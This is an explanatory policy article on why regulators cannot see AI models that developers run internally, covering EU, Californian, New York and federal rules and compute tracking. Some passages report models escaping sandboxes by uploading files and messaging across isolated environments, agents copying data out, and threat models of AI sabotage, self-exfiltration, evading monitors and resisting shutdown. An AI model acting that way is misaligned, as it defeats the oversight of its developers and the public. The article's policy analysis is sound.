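# Why authorities cannot see privately run AI systems, and why few have reason to show them

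## What does it mean for an AI system to run on private infrastructure?

An AI system runs on private infrastructure when one organisation owns or controls the computers it runs on, so outsiders can see what happens on them only if that organisation lets them. Most advanced AI runs this way for at least part of its life. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a new system in data centres it owns or rents, uses it for its own projects for some months, and then may or may not sell access to it. Other firms run AI on their own servers, and armed forces and intelligence services run it on networks with no link to the public internet.

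Regulators, emergency services and other public bodies responsible for spotting danger early learn about privately run AI systems mostly from the people who run them. The developer knows facts about the system that the authority does not know and cannot check, which economists call an information asymmetry.

### Models, weights and agents

The core of such a system is a model, a large mathematical function that turns an input (a question, a page of computer code) into an output. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are stored in files. During training, computers process enormous quantities of data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Developers measure this effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed. Several laws use that number to define frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models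 of their time.

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can do it, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. If a developer publishes the weights for download, the model is called open-weight.

By itself, a model only produces output. It becomes an agent when it is given tools, such as a browser or a command line, and allowed to pursue a task over many steps. An agent can edit files or start other programs. Developers run evaluations, which are sets of scored test tasks, to find out what a model or agent can do. The capability of a model or agent is whatever it can do under serious testing or use, whether or not the developer has told anyone.

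Risky evaluations take place in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it, but sandboxes sometimes fail. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months. According to Scripps News, they included models uploading files to the public internet and exchanging messages between environments that should have been isolated from each other. An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm or went beyond what anyone had authorised, and a near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not.

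### Three settings

Most of the research concerns developers using their own unreleased models. This is usually called internal deployment, meaning that the organisation that built a system uses it for real work but does not offer it to outsiders. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, helped to frame the subject in these terms. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, which includes any model that does privileged work inside the laboratory, such as AI research or maintaining the training systems, even if customers can buy the same model. The wider definition has merit, since a model on public sale can have permissions inside the laboratory that no customer would get. But outsiders can at least test a model that is on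 sale, and they know least about models that have never been released.

An organisation can also run somebody else's model on its own machines. A hedge fund might download an open-weight model, or license a closed one, then adapt it and connect it to its own data. If the weights are public, anyone can study the original. The adapted version and its uses stay out of sight. (A firm that merely sends its questions to the developer's servers is in a different position, because the developer can watch the traffic.)

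Governments also run models on closed networks, where secrecy is required by law. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, the systems of armed forces and intelligence services are the least likely to be documented anywhere outsiders can find, and the most likely to do irreversible damage. The first claim is nearly true by definition, because classified work is kept from outsiders. That secrecy also makes the second claim, which is a judgement, hard to test.

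### What a release gives away

A company that puts a model on the market loses control of what people find out about it. Users complain in public, researchers run their own tests, journalists report on failures and competitors examine the product closely. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, stress that these signals reach a regulator whatever the company chooses to disclose. Internal use produces none of these signals, because the users are employees and information gets out only when the company decides to release it.

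Outsiders sometimes learn about privately run AI systems, mostly by accident, but authorities cannot plan around this. An insider may blow the whistle, or a victim outside the company may notice something an agent has done. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, notes that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI.

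Regulators in other dangerous industries begin oversight without waiting for a product launch. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and to drug companies, which submit trial protocols before testing begins. The comparison is fair about timing but weaker about what is being inspected, because a reactor changes little between visits, while engineers may retrain an internal model several times.

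### One model, from training to release

Suppose a developer begins training a model. Its research leads know the plan. The data-centre operator can see that the chips are busy and the electricity bill is large, but not what the chips are computing. Unless a law requires the developer to tell the authorities about the training, they know nothing specific about it.

Kestrel's training ends in January, and an evaluation team starts testing it. A few dozen people then know roughly what it can do, but their knowledge is incomplete too. Apollo Research warns that developers may start using internal systems before fully assessing them, so that staff discover capabilities in their daily work.

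From February to June, Kestrel is in internal use. Much of the company knows it exists but is bound by confidentiality agreements. Agents built on it write code, run experiments and help to prepare its successor, and engineers keep changing it. Kwon and Casper describe a nearly identical case, in which a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March its abilities may have shifted substantially, although each change looked too small to report, so even people who have read the January evaluation have outdated information. A regulator in California would by now have received a confidential quarterly summary of the risks, without the test data behind it.

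Some developers let in an outside evaluator at this stage. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to give it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models produce before answering. But each company could withdraw without the public being told, and could redact non-public information about itself. An evaluator working under those terms would know a great deal about Kestrel but could publish only some of it.

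In April a Kestrel agent copies internal files to a public website. An engineer notices after three days and shuts the agent down. The detection lag, the time between an event and a given party learning of it, is three days for the developer and has no fixed limit for everyone else. The public learned of OpenAI's six incidents from a report that the company described as voluntary, since no industry-wide standard for such disclosures existed.

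In July the developer gives Kestrel to government testers, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models before release under voluntary arrangements. By the time the testers learn what Kestrel can do, the company's staff have relied on it for about five months. The developer releases Kestrel in August, which brings complaints, tests and press coverage, but the public examines a version with safeguards added. By then the successor may well have finished training and begun its own months of internal use.

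Kestrel is imaginary, but its timeline is realistic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026, and the public read about them on 5 November, when METR published a study of the company. Developers sometimes announce a model they are holding back. AI Frontiers noted that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI said a model still months from release had reached gold-medal standard in the leading mathematics competition. Outsiders then knew that the model existed and had the company's word for one thing it could do.

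### Why the internal model matters

Internal models are not only available earlier than public ones but can also have fewer restrictions, more access and more computing power. Developers often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which carry out any request because nobody has trained them to refuse. Kwon and Casper add that an internal system may read the company's private code, write to parts of it and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. It may also get far more computing power for each task, so the same weights can form a stronger system inside the company than outside it. Charnock and colleagues point out that this extra computing power can raise a model's effective capability well above what its training compute would suggest.

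The companies have reasons to run AI systems privately. Employees are identifiable and the company controls the environment, so weaker safeguards are less reckless than in a public product. Months of private use also leave time for testing. AI Frontiers describes this period as a possible "adaptation buffer", when defenders could use a new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get anything comparable, though this requires someone to tell the defenders about the model.

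In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from effectively zero in February. Scripps News explains that "leads" means Claude takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves. Anthropic also said that Claude had some part in 90% of the work, that about 30,000 agents were active at any given time, and that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring. These figures all come from Anthropic and use its own definitions.

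Self-reports of productivity need careful interpretation. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. These figures are compatible because staff productivity is not a measure of how fast models improve.

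The argument that this deserves outside attention predates the figures. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticized the practice of testing models just before launch. Such tests suit products that mainly endanger their buyers, like cars or toys. As soon as it exists, a powerful model can endanger even people who never use it, so testing it just before release is too late. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can secretly misuse the model, and agents can pursue goals that nobody gave them, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights elsewhere.

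At the time this was largely reasoning about future systems. A year later METR examined real ones and concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down. It expected the limit on resisting shutdown to weaken within months.

### What an authority would need to know

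An authority can know that a system exists, what it can do, or what it is doing now, but knowing one of these does not mean knowing the others. Even listing which systems exist is hard, because one internal model can branch into many variants, each with its own further training and tools, and it is unclear which of them a register should include.

Capability is harder to judge from outside, and the public record can mislead even a careful reader. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that from released models alone one could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had stayed the same, apart from a single jump. That argument fails when the unreleased models are added to the chart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August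 report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models as of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration under way.

A system's activity changes by the hour, so a quarterly document covering 30,000 agents can describe little more than the kinds of task they do and the rules for supervising them. Charnock and colleagues propose questions at about that level of detail: how long agents run without steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to make a model fool its own monitors.

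Who should be asking depends on the danger, and official titles are a poor guide. California's law on frontier models gives a role to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's has large developers register with an office in its Department of Financial Services. By function, the needs look roughly like this:

| Authority | That a system exists | What it can do | What it is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
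| AI regulators and public testing institutes | Which developers hold frontier models, released or not | Test results, including for versions without safeguards | Whether it helps to build its successor, and who checks that work |
| Emergency services | Whom to call at each operator | The worst plausible effect on power, water or hospitals | Whether an incident is still going on, and who can stop it |
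| Cyber agencies | Where the weights are and who might steal them | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Which outside networks its agents can reach |
| Financial supervisors | Which banks and funds depend on the same model | How it behaves in a market shock | What it may trade, lend or pay without a person's approval |

Of the three, disclosing that a system exists reveals the least. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that even secret government programmes keep a register of their decisions about frontier systems, in which the contents of an entry may be classified but its existence may not. Disclosure harms a company more than it might seem to, because competitors who hear about a large training run long before release learn what is coming. METR argues for openness but concedes that hiding a model's existence also gives it some protection from theft.

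## Which laws reach an AI system that has never been released?

Most AI law follows product law in when it starts to apply. A kettle maker can test prototypes freely in its own workshop, and the safety rules begin when it puts a kettle on sale. From then on, strangers can get hurt, and an inspector can buy a kettle and test it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, takes this approach. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, even uses European rules on product sales, chemicals and deforestation to fill gaps in the Act's definitions.

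Laws that take effect at launch are a poor fit for a model used inside the company that developed it, because the company may never launch it. An agent that helps build its own successor is both doing useful work and part of an experiment, so a lawyer can argue equally well that it is a product in use or unfinished research.

Kwon and Casper compared four legal texts as they stood in January 2026: the AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA). They found the same three gaps in all four. First, the scope is unclear, because research exemptions and narrow definitions of "deploy" leave room to argue that internal use isn't covered. Second, assessments happen at fixed moments, while internal systems keep changing. Third, the authority depends on the company for information.

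This lack of information can block enforcement at the start. An authority normally establishes that an activity falls under its law, then demands documents, judges compliance and, if necessary, imposes penalties. To establish that the law covers an internal model, the authority needs to know the model's training compute, capabilities and uses. Only the company knows these, and the authority cannot compel the company to reveal them until it has established that the law applies.

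OpenAI and Anthropic are known to train frontier models, so a regulator knows to write to them, even if it does not know which models to ask about. It has no such clue about a firm that trains a large model for its own research or trading and never sells access to it.

The imaginary model Kestrel, given a different history, can serve as a test case. Its developer is an American company that sells other models and has an office in Dublin. From February to July 2027, the company uses Kestrel internally and retrains it weekly. It never releases any of the roughly 26 versions this produces.

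### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained component, and it becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The duties aimed at the most serious dangers apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model is in this class if it was trained with enough compute. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of such models must address.

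The AI Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. The European Commission cites an estimate of 85%, made while it was preparing the law. Stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement, will not apply before December 2027 because a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them. So proving that an internal coding agent is an AI system under the Act achieves little unless the Act also covers the model inside it.

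Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act makes it difficult to apply the Act to an unreleased system. It covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market.

The best argument for coverage avoids the problem in two steps. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer that connects its model to tools and gives its staff in Dublin access to the resulting agent has therefore put a system into service. The second step is Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. When a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". This reasoning would cover all but a few internal models, because a model without tools or permissions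 is of limited use to its developer.

The same recital exempts a company from these duties when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, adds that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A frontier model would usually be in that category, so its developer could not rely on the exemption.

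Pistillo also considers a bolder reading, in which a company places a model on the market by using it in its own business. Commission guidelines do list use for internal processes among their examples of placing on the market. On this reading, though, "placing on the market" and "putting into service" would mean almost the same thing, and people don't ordinarily say a tool is on the market when nobody outside the company can get it.

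The best argument against coverage is that legislators included "putting into service" in Article 2(1)(a) for systems but not for models. EU courts let a recital clarify an article but not override it. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Kestrel's developer could therefore argue that a model which only does research, and never reaches the market, is not a general-purpose model under the Act.

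Pistillo objects that it would be odd for the law to cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones. This is less odd than it looks, since the law imposes no duties on most of those weaker systems anyway.

A developer could also avoid the rules by confining a model to its Californian staff, because own use has to take place "in the Union". Article 2(1)(c) does cover foreign companies when people in the Union use a system's output, for instance when colleagues in Dublin work with research results that an agent produced in America. But that provision concerns systems, and it is much harder to argue from the system to the model under Recital 97 if nobody has put the system into service in the Union.

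### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI company might well argue that improving AI is science, but Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo looks to EU chemicals law for the boundary. There, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production in a pilot plant counts as product research. By analogy, training a model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would count as scientific research, but using an agent to speed up the next commercial training run would not.

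The analogy is sensible but has no legal force, and Pistillo gives reasons to doubt it. Very large projects can still be science, as the Large Hadron Collider is. EU data protection law defines scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. General findings from a laboratory study may also end up in a product a year later. The wording of Article 2(6) may leave a loophole too. It refers to systems *or* models, so a company might build a special research system around a general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the system.

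Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model "prior to" its being placed on the market or put into service. This exemption concerns work on the model, whereas Article 2(6) concerns research that uses it. If internal use counts as putting the model into service, the Article 2(8) exemption ends when internal use begins. Otherwise, it lasts for as long as the company does not release the model.

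The case for coverage looks stronger for a frontier model that European staff use, mainly because the Commission, which enforces these rules, has published the interpretation that supports it. The case looks weak for a model that only people in California use. Kwon and Casper call the key boundaries untested, and Pistillo still regards the question as open after reviewing all these provisions.

### What the Commission would learn about Kestrel

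Even if the Act fully covered Kestrel, the Commission would learn less about it than one might expect. The practical detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risk. But the Code cannot extend the Act's scope, so it helps only with models that the Act already covers.

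Signatories write two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework is a "high-level description" of the company's procedures. A Model Report describes one model's capabilities and test results, and is due when the company places that model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal systems the Commission would mostly see the framework. This is hard to reconcile with their own use of Recital 97, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, a Model Report should be due as well.

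A signatory has to update its Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model gets additional tools or more computing power per task. The duty arises only when the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" its earlier safety justification, and the company itself makes that judgement. Kestrel's developer could call all 26 rounds of weekly retraining immaterial and never update its report. The rules on systems are no stricter. Under the Commission's guidance, a system's evolution has in principle no legal implications, although substantial modifications may.

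According to the European Commission, providers must notify it when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. This can happen well before a release, so the Commission should hear of Kestrel while it is still in training. But the duty covers only providers, and Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model or system and also places it on the market or puts the system into service. A company that sells other models will find it hard to deny being a provider, though it might still deny that the duty extends to Kestrel. A company that plans to keep everything in-house could argue that it is not a provider at all.

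### The Commission's powers, and their first use

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Commission's powers. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), and it can evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92). It can order a company to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93), usually after a structured dialogue in which the company may offer commitments. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving a misleading answer or refusing access (Article 101).

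A recall achieves nothing when no customer has the model, so the powers that matter for Kestrel are those to ask questions, run tests and order safeguards. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that an Article 91 request must state its legal basis and purpose, and that it covers information needed to show compliance with the duties on model providers. A company that considers its internal model outside the Act could contest a request on the ground that those duties don't apply. The Commission would then have to show that the Act covers the model before it could get the information it needs to show this.

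Mondaq also describes a more intrusive power, in Article 75a, to inspect premises and interview people. It applies to AI systems the AI Office is responsible for, including those a developer builds on its own model. Kestrel's agents would be among them if the company has put them into service in the Union, so the coverage of systems might matter here after all.

The AI Office began by sending companies letters requesting information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first letters to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received questions, and the Commission did not name them. *EU questions dozens of companies using new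 AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes the letters as preliminary to a possible formal investigation.

Some of the questions were about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, the safety questions covered protecting models from physical, human and AI-related risks, independent evaluations, and monitoring models once they are on the market. A company's answer about how well it guards its models could reveal facts about internal ones, but the questions about monitoring do not concern a model like Kestrel.

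The letters may also not have gone to the companies with the most to disclose. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not write to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. Cornelißen notes that the Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a formal request. Such technical dialogues, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice", may well produce franker answers than a formal letter, but outsiders cannot tell what the companies have disclosed in them.

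It is unclear whether every recipient had to answer. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that companies need not reply to simple requests about AI systems, although a wrong reply can lead to a fine. However, it also lists fines for ignoring a request about a general-purpose model. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab 48 pointed out that the requests did not establish a breach by anyone. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Act at the time by saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

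The Commission has been more forceful in public. On 11 September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new powers may not have led to this testing, since Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before August. Staffing also limits what the AI Office can do with any access it gets. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety, and they could hardly follow weekly changes to the internal models of every large developer.

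Insiders can give the Commission the facts it lacks. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three reporting channels, of which only the whistleblower tool is useful for a model like Kestrel. It lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties on general-purpose models. The third channel is for companies that build products on somebody else's model, and Kestrel has no such customers.

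### California and New York

Unlike the AI Act, the two American state laws explicitly mention internal use. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper found the two laws' provisions on internal use nearly identical. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not require the transparency report that a developer must publish before a release. Both laws place separate duties on large frontier developers.

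A developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must review its assessments when it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use.

Neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to hours of use, the number of systems connected to the model, or how far the company relies on the results. A developer whose agents write most of its code could hardly deny extensive use, but one that keeps a powerful model within a single research team might. As Kwon and Casper quote the laws, the word determines when a developer must review its assessments, but the duty to send quarterly summaries does not seem to depend on it, so a company that reads "extensively"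 narrowly would still have to send them to the state.

The summaries are the most regular source of information on internal use in any of the four texts, but neither law gives officials the test data or any other way to check what the company writes. Anyone can read how a company intends to assess the risks of internal use, but only officials learn what it says it found, because companies have to publish reports only when they release a model. There is a case for this secrecy. Companies have legitimate trade secrets in how they build and test models, and a document sent to a public office may leak or be disclosed under transparency laws.

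In California, the developer would send the Office of Emergency Services two summaries for Kestrel's six months, each covering about 13 versions of the model. The developer's framework must explain when it considers a model "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", but the company chooses the criterion, as it does under the European Code. The office would learn the company's opinion of its internal risks. Depending on how the company writes the summaries, the office might not learn that Kestrel exists as a separate model, or how the July version differs from the February one.

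New York officials would know slightly more, because a large frontier developer must register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew its registration every two years. Registration solves part of the circularity, because the state no longer has to guess which companies the law covers. But the register does not show which internal models those companies run or how capable they are. California has no register, so its officials have to work out for themselves which developers are covered.

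New York's law also covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it may not apply if Kestrel's developer trains and uses the model entirely in California.

California's law protects employees better than the RAISE Act does. It requires a large developer to give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and to tell them each month what it is doing about each concern. These protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another team who notices the June version of Kestrel doing something alarming may not be covered. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. Both states also require developers to report serious incidents and to note whether internal use played a part.

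### Federal law and the AIREA bill

The federal government relies mainly on cooperation. Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is voluntary, and a developer that never intends to release a model has little reason to submit it. In an October 2024 National Security Memorandum, President Biden directed the Department of Commerce to concentrate on testing for certain capabilities, including the ability to automate the development of other models. This shows official interest in what Kestrel does, but the memorandum placed no duty on companies.

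AIREA, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy to look for "scheming behavior" and "loss-of-control scenarios", among other dangers. Covered developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Neither state law gives officials comparable powers.

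The bill defines a covered developer as anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which arguably includes a company that builds one to automate its own research. The bill would ban developers that do not comply from deploying a system, but it defines "deploy" as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Kestrel never leaves its developer's custody, so the ban could not apply to it.

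The duty to take part would arguably still apply. If officials knew about Kestrel, they could ask for the weights of any of its versions. But the bill has no register where they could find out that Kestrel exists, and its annual updates to Congress would help little with a model that changes every week. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years, technically in breach of that duty, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it.

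## Can authorities find private AI systems by watching chips and data centres?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. An authority could look for this hardware and trace it to the developer, even if the developer left the model out of its reports. This is a good way to find large sites and their owners, but it reveals very little about which models run there.

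AI chips are easier to count than most goods because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. In principle, a regulator could follow every chip from the factory to the building where it ends up.

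Even without such a system, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and to unidentified owners. The law leaves open how to notice a firm that trains large models for its own use and sells nothing, and a count like this could help. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that around a million chips, enough for several very large clusters, may stay unaccounted for even after further tracing.

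### What a compute threshold measures

Legislators already use hardware indirectly when they define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about a fifth of the peak 8-bit speed that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives for Nvidia's H100, then reaching the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. The European threshold is a tenth as high, so 10,000 chips would reach it in 29 days and 100,000 chips in about three.

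Outsiders have to estimate the total for a given model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If the GPT-5 estimate is right, the total for one of the leading models of 2025 was more than six times the European threshold but still below California's.

A company can also get a more capable system without crossing a threshold:

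- **Later training.** The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Another company could spend twice that much again on further training before the total reached the European threshold.
- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the small model keeps much of the performance, so its own training compute is a poor guide to what it can do.
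- **More computation at run time.** A model can try a problem many times or reason about it for longer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might then take only 10²⁴. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, but none of the three threshold regimes Ansari compares imposes a duty based on run-time computation.
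- **Better algorithms.** Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold lets through stronger models each year. Lowering it would bring in more companies and smaller sites, which are harder to find.

The case for compute thresholds is that they are practical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls them a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Ansari criticises relying on thresholds alone but still considers them a useful first filter. This seems right as long as nobody treats a model below the threshold as harmless.

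### The American reporting rules and their end

For almost fifteen months, the United States had a policy of making companies report their training runs and large computing clusters to the federal government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, instructed the Department of Commerce to collect this information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models covered by the order.

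In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required companies to report every quarter any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, including those planned for the next six months. At the peak speed given above, a cluster at that threshold has roughly 50,000 H100 chips. The Bureau would then have sent the company questions about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests, to be answered within 30 days.

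The duty applied to training a model or possessing a cluster, whether or not the company planned a release. If the training run was large enough, officials would have heard about Kestrel, the imaginary model that its developer never releases, before training began. They might have missed its weekly retraining, because each round would use far less than 10²⁶ operations, but they could have asked about it.

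The rule would have placed little burden on industry. The Bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that compliance would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Confidentiality was the harder problem, because a file listing the large clusters and the security measures around each model's weights would be valuable to spies. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

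President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. A later order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). The reporting requirements for frontier developers lapsed, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*.

Nothing comparable has replaced them at federal level. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing in the 30 days before a model's deployment. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause under which the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing. The clause does not mention reporting duties, but the order did not restore them.

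The Commerce Department has shown that it can act forcefully against a model it already knows about. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, so it affected internal use as well as sales.

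In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require risk plans, incident reports and outside review. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still in committee in September 2026 and that its duties would depend on what a system can do. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says that its audits would instead depend on a company's revenue and resources.

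### Asking the companies that rent out or sell the chips

Many developers rent their computing power, so the cloud companies that supply it could tell the authorities about them. Banks already have to check who their customers are and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for cloud companies. The government would set a compute threshold and adjust it over time, and providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Officials would build the expertise to run the scheme and coordinate it with other countries.

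The Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal also covered foreign resellers, because hackers often rent through them. It did not cover American customers, so Kestrel's developer could have rented any number of chips without being reported.

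Cloud companies would have had a lot to build to comply with the rule. In an earlier consultation, they told the Bureau that they had no standard set of customer data and normally required only an email address and a payment method. Some respondents expected skilled hackers to get around identity checks anyway. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still described the rule as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, Trump had revoked one of the two orders behind it.

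Any scheme of this kind depends on the provider and the customer being different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, which could report on them. Google, Meta and xAI run large data centres of their own, where each would have to report on itself. A know-your-customer rule could therefore detect Kestrel if it ran on rented chips but miss it if its developer owned them. The September 2024 rule would have closed this gap, because it placed the reporting duty on whoever possessed the cluster.

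A company with its own data centre usually still has to buy its chips, so authorities could also get information from the seller. The Chip Security Act, a bill aimed at stopping chip smuggling to China, would require chipmakers to track where their advanced processors are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three permitted methods: inspecting facilities, collecting statements from companies, or having each chip send a signal that can be used to work out its location.

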